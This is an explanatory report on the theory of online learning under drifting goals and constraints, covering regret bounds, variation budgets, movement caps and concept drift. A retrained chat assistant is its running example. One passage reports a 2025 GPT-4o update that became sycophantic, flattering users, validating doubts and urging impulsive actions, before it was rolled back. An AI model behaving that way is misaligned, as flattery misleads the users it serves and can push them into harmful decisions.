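# Limits on staying safe while adapting to drifting goals

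## What does it mean to follow a moving goal and stay safe?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies procedures that act repeatedly and find out how well each action did only after taking it. Older results compare such a procedure with the best single action it could have taken every time. Later work lets the best action change over time, and some of it adds rules that the procedure must follow while it learns. This research bears on how much an AI system must get wrong simply because the people it keeps adjusting to change what they want.

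For example, a developer might retrain a chat assistant every month using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Users' tastes change over time, and people who liked long, careful answers in spring want short ones by autumn. The developer's written rules also change, such as those on how far the assistant may go in giving medical advice.

Real systems work much like this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. One update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. The rules change as well. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. Updates can also come much more often than monthly. *Improving Composer through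 real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains a coding assistant on live user responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours.

In online learning, each month is a *round*, and the number of rounds over which we judge the assistant is the *horizon*, T. The *learner* is any procedure that picks the next version using only what it has seen so far. Here it is the whole retraining process, including the staff. The version that ships in round t is the *action*, x_t. The month's ratings come in afterwards and determine the *loss* f_t(x_t), for example, the share of answers that users marked down. The f has a subscript because users can change their minds, so the same version can have a different loss next month. A rule becomes a *constraint*, written g_t(x) ≤ 0. If the developer tolerates at most five bad medical answers per thousand,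 then g_t(x) is the number that version x gives per thousand, minus five.

How much the learner sees makes a large difference. With *full-information feedback*, it sees the whole function f_t, which here would mean knowing how users would have rated every version the developer could have shipped. With *bandit feedback*, it sees only the loss of the version that did ship. *Comparison feedback* gives even less information, only which of two answers a user picked. The assistant's developer gets only a mixture of bandit and comparison feedback.

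### Why follow current wishes at all?

The developer could also stop retraining. Under *static alignment*, a system keeps serving the wishes people had at training time, while under *dynamic alignment* its goal is whatever people want now. Ordinary preference training tends towards static alignment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the system to score well on that model. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) points out that this method assumes that preferences don't change.

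The main argument for dynamic alignment is that recorded wishes become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that keeps a running average of the user's past values, and contact with the assistant pulls the user back towards that average while social conditions change. The stronger the pull, the further users lag behind those conditions and the worse they do. Updating the average faster helps in the model, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that it could cause oscillations in practice.

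But part of that result follows from how the model scores people. It rates them by how close their values are to the current social environment, so every shift in that environment counts as one worth following. Tomašev and colleagues concede this, and say that anchoring to older preferences might protect people against some shifts, such as the erosion of human rights protections.

A more mundane objection is that ratings are a poor record of what people want, so a learner can follow them faithfully and still move away from people's wishes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that included the new ratings signal, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Small-scale tests had looked fine because the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April. Its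 early assessment was that several changes, including the ratings signal, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Once people's preferences change, alignment has no definite meaning until somebody decides which preferences count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that training by imitation favours the preferences people showed early on, RLHF favours their later judgments, and recommender systems favour whatever engages them right now. Regret analysis takes the losses f_t as given, so it starts only after somebody has chosen which preferences count. If a developer picks the wrong losses, the analysis will precisely measure performance on the wrong goal.

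### Regret

A total loss means little on its own, since there may be months in which no version would have pleased anybody. Theorists therefore subtract the loss of some *comparator*, an action or sequence of actions that serves as the yardstick, and call the difference *regret*:

- static regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x)
- dynamic regret = Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ f_t(u_t)

Static regret compares the learner over all T rounds with the best single fixed action in hindsight, while dynamic regret compares it with a sequence u_1, …, u_T that may change every round. If all the u_t are equal, the dynamic comparison reduces to a static one, which is why Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger.

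Suppose the developer can ship either a brief version or a thorough one. Over 100 months, the brief version is right for the first 50 and the thorough one for the last 50. Each month, the right version loses 0 and the wrong one loses 1. A learner that ignores the ratings and always ships the brief version loses 50. Always shipping the thorough version would also have lost 50, so the learner's static regret is zero. A comparator that switches once, after month 50, loses nothing, so the learner's dynamic regret against it is 50. Over T months with the switch halfway through, the dynamic regret is T/2, so the average shortfall stays at 1/2 per month however long the horizon.

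Choosing a single compromise action doesn't solve this problem. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which each action x is a number from −1 to 2, and the loss is x² in the first half of T rounds and x² − 2x in the second. The best action is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed action is ½, which is not the best choice in any round, and its total loss is T/4 higher than that of switching from 0 to 1 at the halfway point.

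The strictest choice of moving comparator sets u_t to the best action in each round. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, caution that this can encourage overfitting, because one round's loss may reflect the particular sample rather than the underlying distribution. For example, if many students arrive in exam month and want everything short, their requests may not reflect what users in general want. The usual remedy is to allow any comparator and let the guarantee weaken the more the comparator moves.

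Theorists hope for *sublinear* regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round tends to zero. For example, regret equal to √T is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, so the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

### Broken rules

It may seem odd to tolerate any rule-breaking. The reason is timing. As *Simultaneously Achieving Sublinear Regret and Constraint Violations for Online Convex Optimization* (2021) explains, the learner does not know g_t when it acts, so it can hardly satisfy the rule in every round, and the theory asks it to keep the rules over the long run. There are two quite different ways to add up the breaches:

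- soft violation = max(0, Σ g_t(x_t))
- hard violation = Σ max(0, g_t(x_t))

If the limit is again five bad medical answers per thousand, and the assistant gives 3, 8, 3 and 6 per thousand over four months, the values of g_t are −2, +3, −2 and +1. They add up to zero, so the soft violation is zero even though the assistant exceeded the limit in two of the months. The hard violation counts only the excesses, 3 and 1, so it is 4.

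Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, object to the soft measure because a few rounds with plenty of slack can offset breaches in many others. They conclude that it suits only constraints that are cumulative by nature. An energy budget fits this description because savings in any hour count equally toward the total, but medical advice does not, because a careful third month does not undo harm done to a patient in the second. The literature is not always this strict. Si Salem (2026), in *Bandits in Flux*, remarks that even rare violations can do significant damage in the applications at issue, but still measures violation by the soft sum.

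Papers differ in what they call a "hard" constraint. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) uses "hard", as this report does, for total violation in which safe rounds cannot cancel unsafe ones. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026) calls constraints on that same total "soft" and keeps "hard" for rules that the learner satisfies in every round with high probability. The two demands are very different. A non-cancelling total of √T over T rounds is sublinear, so the average violation per round shrinks toward zero, but the total keeps growing and the learner may never stop breaking the rules.

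Many guarantees also need a *safety margin*, called the Slater condition in mathematics, which means that some available action satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Si Salem assumes that one action, or one fixed random mixture of actions, has g_t(x) ≤ −ρ in every round, for some ρ > 0. A version of the assistant that refuses nearly all medical questions, and so gives only two bad answers per thousand, has a margin of three. Users may hate this version, but it only has to stay safe as the rules change. Even that may not hold, because the margin could disappear if next year's rules count a needless refusal as a breach.

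The constraints also apply to the comparator. Si Salem measures regret against the lowest-loss sequence of actions that satisfies each round's constraint, so the learner does not have to match a sequence that violates any constraint.

### How much has the target moved?

The simplest measure of drift is the *number of changes*, that is, how often the best action differs from the one before. *Path length*, P, is the total distance the comparator travels, Σ ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖. When a learner picks from a short list of experts whose advice it can take, these are much the same thing, and *Improved Dynamic Regret for Non-degenerate Functions* (2016) describes path length in that setting as just the number of times the expert changes. The *variation budget*, V, concerns the losses themselves. From each round to the next one takes the action whose loss changed most, and the sum of those largest changes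 may not exceed V:

Σ max over x of |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V

Path length can be large when variation is small, and vice versa. Si Salem gives two small examples, which fit the brief and thorough versions well. In the first, the two versions take turns at being better every month for 100 months, but the worse one only ever has a loss of 0.01. The best action switches 99 times while the losses hardly change. In the second, the brief version always has a loss of 0, and the thorough version's loss jumps between 1 and ½. The losses change a great deal, but only for a version that nobody should ship, so the best action stays the same. The table compares both examples with the swap at half time. It counts a full switch between versions as a distance of 2, because one version's probability falls by 1 and the other's rises by 1.

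| Pattern over 100 months | Changes of best action | Path length | Variation | Extra loss of the best fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One swap at half time | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Best version alternates, tiny stakes | 99 | 198 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Only the worse version's loss jumps | 0 | 0 | 49.5 | 0 |

The last column shows how much a developer would lose by choosing the best single version of the assistant and never changing it. This loss is by far the largest for the one-swap pattern, even though that pattern has very little drift on all three measures. Low drift gives a learner that adapts a fair chance of keeping up, but it doesn't justify leaving the assistant unchanged.

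A variation budget doesn't restrict the timing of change, so either one large shock or a slow drift can use it up. Besbes and colleagues describe a target that keeps moving, by 1/√t in round t. Its total variation V over T rounds is roughly 2√T, so the *drift rate*, V/T, falls from about 0.2 per round over 100 rounds to about 0.02 over 10,000. Constraints can change even when the goal doesn't, so their variation has to be measured separately.

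### What a lower bound claims

An upper bound guarantees that one particular learner loses at most a certain amount on every problem in a stated class. A lower bound applies to all learners, and means that for each one there is some problem in the class on which it loses at least a certain amount. That problem can depend on the learner. In the game Besbes and colleagues define, the decision-maker first commits to a policy, and nature then selects the sequence of losses that is worst for that policy, within the variation budget.

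The bad case therefore differs from learner to learner. For a learner that always ships the brief version, it is the swap at half time. A learner that changes version after every bad month handles that swap almost perfectly, losing 1 where the first learner lost 50. But if the better version alternates every month, with a full point at stake, the second learner switches one month late each time and can lose in every round, while a learner that ignored the ratings would have lost in only half of them. No sequence has to be bad for every learner (one that happened to alternate in step would lose nothing). The lower bound rules out only a learner that does well on every sequence.

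A lower bound therefore doesn't show how often the bad cases occur. Besbes and colleagues argue that in most applications the environment is far less harsh than an adversary who can change anything at any time, which is part of why they put a budget on change. The bound also applies only to the class of problems it was proved for. If a developer knows that the rules change only once a year, on a date announced in advance, many of the worst sequences can't happen, and a bound that relied on them no longer applies.

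## How much performance must any learner lose when its goal drifts?

Suppose for now that the assistant only has to please users and has no rules to follow. The performance it must lose then depends on how the variation budget V compares with the number of rounds T. Besbes and colleagues proved that sublinear regret against the best action in each round is possible if V is sublinear in T. If V grows in proportion to T, every learner's worst-case regret does too.

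In a simple example of the impossible case, a fair coin decides each month whether the brief or the thorough version is right, and choosing the wrong one loses a full point. Past ratings carry no information about the next toss, so any learner is wrong half the time on average and loses about T/2 points over T months. A comparator that switches with the coin loses nothing, so the learner's regret is about T/2. The right version changes in about half of the months, so the variation V is also about T/2. With a tenth of a point at stake, regret and variation both shrink to about T/20, but they still grow in proportion to T. Full information would not help, because the learner sees each loss function only after acting.

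This distinction between sublinear and proportional budgets is of little use, though, to a developer with a fixed horizon. A variation of 10 over 100 rounds is consistent both with V growing like √T and with V always equaling T/10. The developer needs the actual rates to learn anything about a particular T and V.

### Drift is cheap without noise

Suppose a learner with full information always replays the action that was best in the previous round. If no action's loss has changed by more than v since then, the replayed action has become at most v worse and any other action at most v better, so the replayed action is at most 2v worse than the new best one. Summed over all rounds, the regret is at most 2V plus the first round's regret, where V is the sum of the per-round values of v. With V = 10, this bound is about 20 points, whether there are 100 rounds or 10,000.

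Real feedback is noisy. A month's ratings come from whichever users happened to click, so a small difference between two versions shows up only after averaging over many months, and by then the goal has moved. Besbes and colleagues analyse two kinds of noisy feedback. In the first, a noisy form of bandit feedback, the learner sees the loss of its chosen action plus a random error. In the second, it sees a noisy *gradient*, the slope of the loss at the chosen action, which shows which way to adjust. They also assume that the losses are *convex*, which means that the graph has a single valley, possibly with a flat floor, and going downhill always leads to a best action.

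### The lower bound, step by step

The proof constructs a sequence of losses that no learner can follow well. It divides the T rounds into blocks of H rounds each. At the start of each block, a coin toss selects one of two losses, which then applies for the whole block. One loss slightly favours the brief version and the other the thorough version. Let δ be the amount a learner loses per round by choosing the version that the current loss doesn't favour.

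Averaging H noisy readings, each with an error of about 1, leaves an error of about 1/√H. If δ is also about 1/√H, the learner cannot reliably tell the two losses apart even at the end of the block. It therefore has a substantial chance of being on the wrong side in every round, and by the time it has gathered enough evidence, nature tosses the coin again. Leaving out constants:

- regret ≈ T × δ = T/√H
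- variation used ≈ (T/H) × δ = T/H^(3/2)

Shorter blocks allow a larger δ and so more regret, but they also use up the budget faster. Setting T/H^(3/2) equal to V gives H = (T/V)^(2/3), and substituting this into T/√H gives regret of V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

With T = 10,000 and V = 10, H is 100, so there are 100 blocks, and δ is 0.1. The changes between blocks add up to 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the budget. The regret is of order 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, or 0.1 per round. The learner that saw everything without noise lost about 20 on the same budget.

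Other block lengths produce less regret. With blocks of 400 rounds, the gap has to shrink to 0.05 to stay hidden, so the regret falls to about 500. With blocks of 25 rounds, a gap of 0.2 would stay hidden, but 400 changes of that size would use 80 points of variation. The budget allows only 0.025 per change, so the regret falls to about 250.

In the full proof, the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the two losses are nearly flat lines with opposite slopes, bent upwards near the ends so that the best actions lie at about ¾ and ¼. Besbes and colleagues bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the learner would see under each loss. This is a standard measure of how much two sources of data differ, and when it is small, any rule for guessing which loss is in force must fail with some minimum probability. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, any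 such rule has at least about a 9% chance of guessing wrong under at least one of the two losses.

That 9% and some generous rounding make the proved constant tiny. For this noise level, the explicit bound is about 0.0046 × V^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is roughly 5 points, not 1,000, over the 10,000 rounds. The theorem is therefore a much better guide to how the unavoidable loss grows than to how large it is. For example, if V rises eightfold over the same horizon, the bound doubles.

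### Forgetting on schedule

A simple method achieves the same rate. The learner runs a standard algorithm for a fixed goal and restarts it from scratch every H rounds. For the assistant, this would mean retraining at fixed intervals using only the ratings since the last restart. The paper uses *online gradient descent*, which takes a small step to reduce the loss after every round.

The regret of this method has two parts. Within a block, gradient descent loses about √H compared with the block's best fixed action, and with T/H blocks this comes to T/√H. But the best fixed action is itself worse than switching every round. If the losses change by some amount v during the block, the action that was best at the start is never more than 2v worse than the current best, by the same reasoning as for the replaying learner. Over H rounds that costs at most 2Hv, and over all blocks at most 2HV. The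 total is about

T/√H + 2HV.

Longer blocks reduce the first term because the learner averages more data, but they increase the second because the data are older. A block length of (T/V)^(2/3) balances the two and gives an upper bound of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3). The lower bound is also largest at this length. In the example, the learner should forget everything roughly every 100 rounds, and the two terms come to 1,000 and 2,000.

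Restarting was mainly a way to prove the result. Besbes and colleagues show that gradient descent reaches the same rate without restarts if it uses a fixed step size proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), so more drift calls for larger steps. The usual schedules of shrinking steps can do badly because the learner gradually stops responding to the drift. Both methods, with and without restarts, have the drawback that the developer must know V in advance.

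The upper and lower bounds have the same rate but differ greatly in size. The explicit guarantee for restarting has a constant larger than 4, so in the example it allows a loss of more than 4,000 points, while the lower bound is about 5 points. Besbes and colleagues call the constants an important open question.

### Curvature and feedback

The rate improves if the losses are *strongly convex*, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed multiple of x². Near the minimum, missing the best action by a distance ε adds only about ε² to the loss. With noisy gradients, a learner can locate the minimum to within about 1/√H over a block of H rounds, so it loses only about 1/H per round and T/H overall. In this case, Besbes and colleagues measure variation only over the region between the best actions. Each change there is also about 1/H, so the T/H changes add up to T/H². Setting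 this total equal to V gives H = √(T/V) and a regret of √(VT), or about 316 in the example.

The advantage disappears if the learner sees only noisy losses. Besbes and colleagues could not settle the case where the learner sees only the values of losses that are convex but not strongly convex. Their best rate was V^(1/5)T^(4/5). Liu, Baudry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization*, settled it with an algorithm that reaches V^(1/3)T^(2/3) but is too slow to be practical. Their fast algorithm reaches only V^(1/5)T^(4/5), which in the example means about 2,500 points instead of 1,000.

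| Losses | Feedback | Best rate, fixed goal | Best rate, drifting goal | Order at T = 10,000, V = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy gradient | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 100 → 1,000 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | log T | √(VT) | 9 → 316 |
| Strongly convex | Noisy loss value | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 100 → 1,000 |
| Convex | Loss value | √T | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 100 → 1,000 |

The last column omits constants, and the final row also omits logarithmic factors. Besbes and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the "price of non-stationarity". Even a constant V, such as a single swap of tastes at an unknown time, raises the worst case from √T to T^(2/3) in three of the four rows. For the worst case to stay at √T in those rows, V has to be as small as 1/√T, or 0.01 over the whole 10,000 rounds.

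In their simulations of several patterns of change with a fixed variation, the restarted algorithm's regret was between 0.05 and 0.94 times √T with noisy gradients, and between 2.09 and 2.88 times T^(2/3) with noisy losses. These results come from particular algorithms on particular patterns, so they don't strengthen the lower bound, but they suggest that assuming a constant near 1 in the rates is not absurd.

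### When the losses themselves are noisy

A variation budget describes some problems poorly. If the losses fluctuate randomly from month to month, as when students skew the ratings in exam months, V is of order T and the bounds above give no useful guarantee, even though users' underlying tastes may have barely changed. Path length P suits this case better because the comparator can be chosen to follow only the slower changes.

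Zhang, Lu and Zhou proved in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2018) that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(T(1+P)) over T rounds against comparators of path length P. This is roughly √(PT) when P is large. The formula assumes that the actions lie within a distance of 1 of each other and that the losses have slopes of at most 1. Dividing the rounds into blocks of H also explains this rate. If the losses within a block are randomly scattered, any learner has a regret of about √H relative to the block's best fixed action. A comparator that crosses the whole range between blocks has a path length P of about T/H. The total regret over the T/H blocks is then about (T/H) × √H = T/√H, which equals √(PT) for P = T/H. With P = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is of order 330.

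This bound holds even with full information. It doesn't contradict the earlier result that replaying last round's best action loses little performance, because in this construction random scatter mostly determines which action was best last round.

Plain gradient descent with the usual step size guarantees only √T(1+P), about 1,100 in the same example. To close the gap, Zhang, Lu and Zhou run several copies of gradient descent, each with a step size suited to a different path length, and shift weight towards the copies that have done best. The combined method's guarantee matches the lower bound.

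With bandit feedback and strongly convex losses, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order P^(2/5)T^(3/5) in one dimension, while their algorithm guarantees P^(1/3)T^(2/3). With the same P and T, these come to about 630 and 1,000, and the true rate is known only to lie between them. *Non-Stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (He, Jiang and Zhang, 2025) shows that a learner that sees the losses of two actions in each round does much better, getting back to √(dT(1+P)), where d is the number of dimensions in which actions can differ. A developer could get similar feedback by testing two versions on different users in the same month.

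### More things to get wrong

So far the assistant has varied only in how brief or thorough it is. Real assistants also differ in warmth, caution, formality and much else, and users' tastes in each can drift. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) studies *linear bandits*, in which an action's reward is a weighted sum of its d features and the learner doesn't know the weights. Here the variation budget limits the total distance the weights move.

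Their lower bound is of order d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3), and the proof again divides the rounds into blocks. In each block, each of the d weights takes a small positive or negative value, and the learner has to work out all the signs from a single noisy reward per round. The learner loses about d√H per block, or dT/√H in total. The weights can move by about d/√H between blocks, or dT/H^(3/2) in total. Setting this total movement equal to the budget V gives the stated rate. Liu and colleagues prove the same dependence on d for strongly convex losses and show that a fast algorithm achieves it.

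With T = 10,000 and V = 10, eight features raise the order of the bound from 1,000 to 4,000. At about 32 features it reaches 10,000, the number of rounds, so the learner may lose a fixed share of what is at stake in every round. The hard case, however, requires all the weights to shift independently. People's tastes may well move together, with a few underlying trends accounting for most of the change. The relevant d could then be much smaller than the number of features.

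Regret can also depend on the dimension because of how drift is measured. V counts the largest change in loss over all actions. A developer might instead track the average change, for instance by asking users to rate a random sample of possible versions each month. Chen, Wang and Wang (2018) derived the regret rates for such averages in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures*. For smooth, strongly convex losses with noisy gradients, an average change of v per round allows a worst-case regret of order T × v^(2/(4+d)). If v = 0.001, which is the earlier budget of 10 spread over 10,000 rounds, the regret is of order 630 in one dimension and 3,700 in ten, compared with 316 in any dimension under the largest-change measure.

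This is because the losses can change a lot in a small region around the best action and nowhere else. In ten dimensions, that region is a tiny fraction of all possible actions, so the change barely affects an average over all of them. A small average drift is therefore weak evidence that the goal has not moved.

### Paying for each update

All these results assume that the learner can switch to any action without penalty. In practice, somebody has to test and approve a new version, and a large change needs more review than a small one. Research on *smoothed online learning* accounts for this by adding a penalty for the distance between consecutive actions to the learner's ordinary losses.

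Penalizing the learner for moving has little effect on the rate. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, show that regret plus movement cost can still be kept to order √(T(1+P)). *Understand Dynamic Regret with Switching Cost for Online Decision Making* (2019) had already reported that the penalty leaves this order unchanged. This holds for gradient descent because its best step size against a comparator of path length P is about √((1+P)/T), so over T rounds it travels at most about √(T(1+P)), and the penalty for that distance is no larger than the regret the learner incurs anyway.

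The rate doesn't improve even if the learner sees each loss function before it acts. Zhang, He and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for this case. Although the learner knows its current goal perfectly, it is penalized for moving, so it still has to decide whether a change will last long enough to be worth following.

### A hard limit on movement

If a review team can handle only a certain amount of change, the learner faces a cap on movement rather than a fixed price per review. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, studies a learner whose total movement over the horizon may not exceed an allowance S. If S is below a small constant multiple of P, every such learner has linear regret on some problem, including problems on which a learner free to move would have sublinear regret.

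The construction is a *square wave*. On a scale where 0 is the briefest version and 1 the most thorough, the loss in each round is the distance between the assistant's setting and the users' favourite. The favourite starts at 0 and switches between 0 and 1 after long blocks of equal length. There is no noise, and the learner knows the whole schedule in advance.

With T = 10,000 and P = 100, the favourite makes 100 jumps between 101 blocks of 99 rounds. In any two neighbouring blocks, the favourite is at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. A learner that stays still through both loses 99 points in total wherever it stands, because its distances from 0 and 1 add up to 1. Moving by a total of m saves at most 99 × m points. The blocks contain 50 separate pairs, so a learner with a movement allowance of S must lose at least 99 × (50 − S) points. If the reviewers can approve only five full swings,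 the learner must lose at least 4,455 points, or about 0.45 per round.

Patel's general theorem covers every path length, so its bound is weaker. When the range of actions and the slope both equal 1, the regret is at least (T/8)(1 − 8S/P), which is positive only when S is less than P/8. If S/P stays fixed below 1/8, this lower bound on regret per round does not shrink as the horizon grows.

Better prediction doesn't help with this problem. Patel's learner already knows everything, and it fails because the penalty for moving where it should is too large. In the block argument of Besbes and colleagues, by contrast, a learner that knew the current loss would lose no performance.

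Under a cap, a drifting goal causes large losses when it swings right across the range and stays there long enough to matter. A long path alone does not cause them. Suppose the favourite takes a random step of 0.001 up or down in each of 10,000 rounds. It travels a total distance of 10 but typically ends up only about 0.1 from where it began, so a learner that never moves loses little. For the assistant, a lasting reversal in taste would use far more of the reviewers' capacity than month-to-month fluctuation with the same path length.

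Earlier research also studied hard caps on the number of changes or the total distance, but the work that Zhang, He and colleagues review measures static regret, which compares the learner with the best fixed action. Because that action never moves, the question of whether the learner can follow it within the cap does not arise.

Patel's simulations suggest that the real threshold is close to S = P, well above the proved one. On square waves of 4,000 rounds with three different path lengths, a near-optimal learner lost about ½(1 − S/P) per round, and the loss reached zero only when the allowance S equalled the path length P. For a shorter wave, with T = 240 and P = 29, an exact calculation gave an unavoidable loss of 0.364 per round when S was a quarter of P, compared with 0.375 from the formula.

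In another test P was √T, so a learner free to move should lose less per round as the horizon grows. Its loss per round fell from 0.060 to 0.011 as T went from 250 to 8,000. A learner with an allowance of P/4 lost between 0.492 and 0.500 per round at every horizon. By Patel's own formula, a near-optimal learner with the same allowance would have lost less, about 0.375, but that loss doesn't shrink with T either.

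Patel also used five daily series as moving goals: the S&P 500 index, the euro–dollar exchange rate, crude oil, Bitcoin and the temperature in New York. In all five, losses stayed high when S was much smaller than P and dropped near S = P. Patel points out that a series of fixed length cannot show whether regret is linear, so these tests are evidence only of where the transition lies.

Above the threshold, the best possible rate is unknown. Gradient descent can stay within any cap S if its steps are small enough, and Patel shows that its regret is then sublinear, provided that S grows faster than P but more slowly than T. The regret bound includes a term of order TP/S, which can be large. With T = 10,000 and P = 100, the bound is about 1,500 when S = 1,000 and about 5,100 when S = 200. When S = 100, the bound gives no useful limit, although on the square wave that cap would allow a learner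 to follow the goal perfectly.

Nobody has shown whether this extra term is unavoidable for every learner or only for gradient descent. The square wave can't settle the question, because it becomes harmless once S reaches P. A gradually drifting goal doesn't obviously settle it either, since a learner can follow the goal with about P of extra movement once it can locate the goal from the losses.

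## How fast can a goal move before a required accuracy is out of reach?

Suppose a developer requires the assistant's average excess loss, which is its dynamic regret divided by T, to stay below ε. This limits how fast the goal can drift. If regret is V^(1/3)T^(2/3), the average is (V/T)^(1/3), so the drift rate V/T must be below ε³. If regret is √(VT), the average is √(V/T), so the drift rate must be below ε². Neither limit depends on the horizon T, provided T is long enough for the learner to have learned a fixed goal.

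The power depends on the losses and the feedback. The table converts the rates that Besbes and colleagues and later researchers proved, without constants.

| Losses | Feedback | Tolerable drift per round | At ε = 0.1 | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Whole loss function, no noise | ε | 0.1 | 2 times slower |
| Strongly convex | Noisy gradient | ε² | 0.01 | 4 times slower |
| Convex | Noisy gradient | ε³ | 0.001 | 8 times slower |
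| Convex or strongly convex | Noisy loss value | ε³ | 0.001 | 8 times slower |
| Convex, using the fast known algorithm | Noisy loss value | ε⁵ | 0.00001 | 32 times slower |

Ratings of the shipped version are noisy loss values, so the limit of ε³ applies to the assistant. With the same amount of feedback per round, the developer can halve the excess loss only if users' tastes move one-eighth as fast. If the weights on d features all drift separately, the rate is d^(2/3)V^(1/3)T^(2/3) and the limit falls to ε³/d², so with eight features tastes can move only 1/64 as fast as with one.

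Converting a loss into a speed also cubes the constants. The explicit guarantee for the restarting learner has a constant above 4, so it ensures an average excess loss of 0.1 only for drift rates below about 1/64,000. The explicit lower bound has a constant of about 0.0046, so even a drift of a full point per round would force a loss of only that much, and the bound rules out no speed at this accuracy. The coin-toss example gives a more useful limit, because with slightly more than 0.2 points at stake on each toss, the drift and the unavoidable loss are both slightly above 0.1 per round. These results therefore put the highest tolerable speed between about 1/64,000 and 0.1.

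### How much to remember

The cube comes from the same trade-off between noise and age that sets the best interval between restarts. Suppose the developer estimates the share of users who prefer brief answers by asking one random user per round and averaging the last w replies. The true share moves by δ per round, always in the same direction.

If a single reply has a standard deviation of σ, averaging w of them leaves a typical error of σ/√w. The replies are also about w/2 rounds old on average, so the estimate lags behind the true share by about wδ/2. Together the error is about

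σ/√w + wδ/2.

The sum is smallest where its slope in w is zero, which happens when w^(3/2) = σ/δ, or w = (σ/δ)^(2/3). Substituting this back gives an error of 1.5 × (σ²δ)^(1/3). For the error to stay within ε, the drift can be at most

δ = 8ε³/(27σ²).

Yes-or-no replies have a standard deviation of about 0.5 when users are evenly split. For an accuracy of ε = 0.1, or ten percentage points, the share of users answering yes can then move by at most about 0.0012 per round, and the best memory length is about 56 replies. For ε = 0.05, the tolerable drift falls to an eighth of that, about 0.00015 per round, and the best memory length is 225 replies.

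These figures allow for only one standard error of noise, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't guarantee the required accuracy. With the best window, noise accounts for two-thirds of the permitted error and lag for the rest. If the noise is roughly normal, the estimate is off by more than 0.1 in about 18% of rounds. Allowing for two standard errors reduces this to about 2%, but cuts the tolerable drift by three-quarters, to about 0.0003 per round. Errors above 0.1 also tend to occur in consecutive rounds, because successive windows share all but one of their replies.

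The formula limits the drift per reply. Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, suggest using limits of this type to set a sampling schedule. Their example is an assembly line whose machines slowly go out of alignment, where somebody has to decide how often to inspect the products. If the share of users who prefer brief answers moves by one percentage point a month, the developer needs about nine replies a month to stay within ten points (at one standard error), and about 68 to stay within five.

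A popular assistant collects far more ratings than that, so its developer might hardly notice this limit. However, more ratings reduce only random error. If the people who give ratings differ from other users, their average stays wrong however many of them respond. An assistant updated monthly also goes somewhat out of date between updates, even if the developer had perfect data on the day each version shipped.

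The same trade-off arises when a learner keeps a running estimate and moves it part of the way towards each new reading, so that old readings gradually lose influence. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) bounds this learner's summed squared error by three terms, which come from a bad starting point, noise and lag. Larger steps shrink the starting-point and lag terms but increase the noise term. For a target that moves by δ each round, balancing noise against lag again gives a typical error proportional to (σ²δ)^(1/3).

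Helmbold and Long wondered whether gradually declining weights on past data would do much better than a sharp cut-off. *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses general weightings under both sudden breaks and smooth drift. In all the cases it covers, the best weights still balance learning error against drift error.

The cubic relationship also appears in simulations. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) uses a sliding window to classify an optimisation problem into one of several regimes while the data drift in a straight line. The theory predicts that the tolerable drift speed grows with the cube of the margin by which the problem falls inside its regime. In the simulations, the classifier broke down within 20% of the predicted speed.

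### Following a drifting rule

Besides an overall share, an assistant needs a rule for deciding, for each request, whether the user wants a brief answer. Learning theorists call such a yes-or-no rule a *concept*, and they have studied drifting concepts since the early 1990s. Helmbold and Long compare the learner to Rip van Winkle, who woke from a 20-year sleep out of step with the world, and ask how long one can nap before losing touch.

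In each round of this model, the learner receives a random request, predicts yes or no, and then sees the correct answer. The true rule may change between rounds, but the old and new rules can disagree on at most a share Δ of requests. An adversary chooses the whole sequence of rules before any requests arrive. The learner tracks the rule with accuracy ε if, after some start-up period, its probability of a mistake is at most ε in every round.

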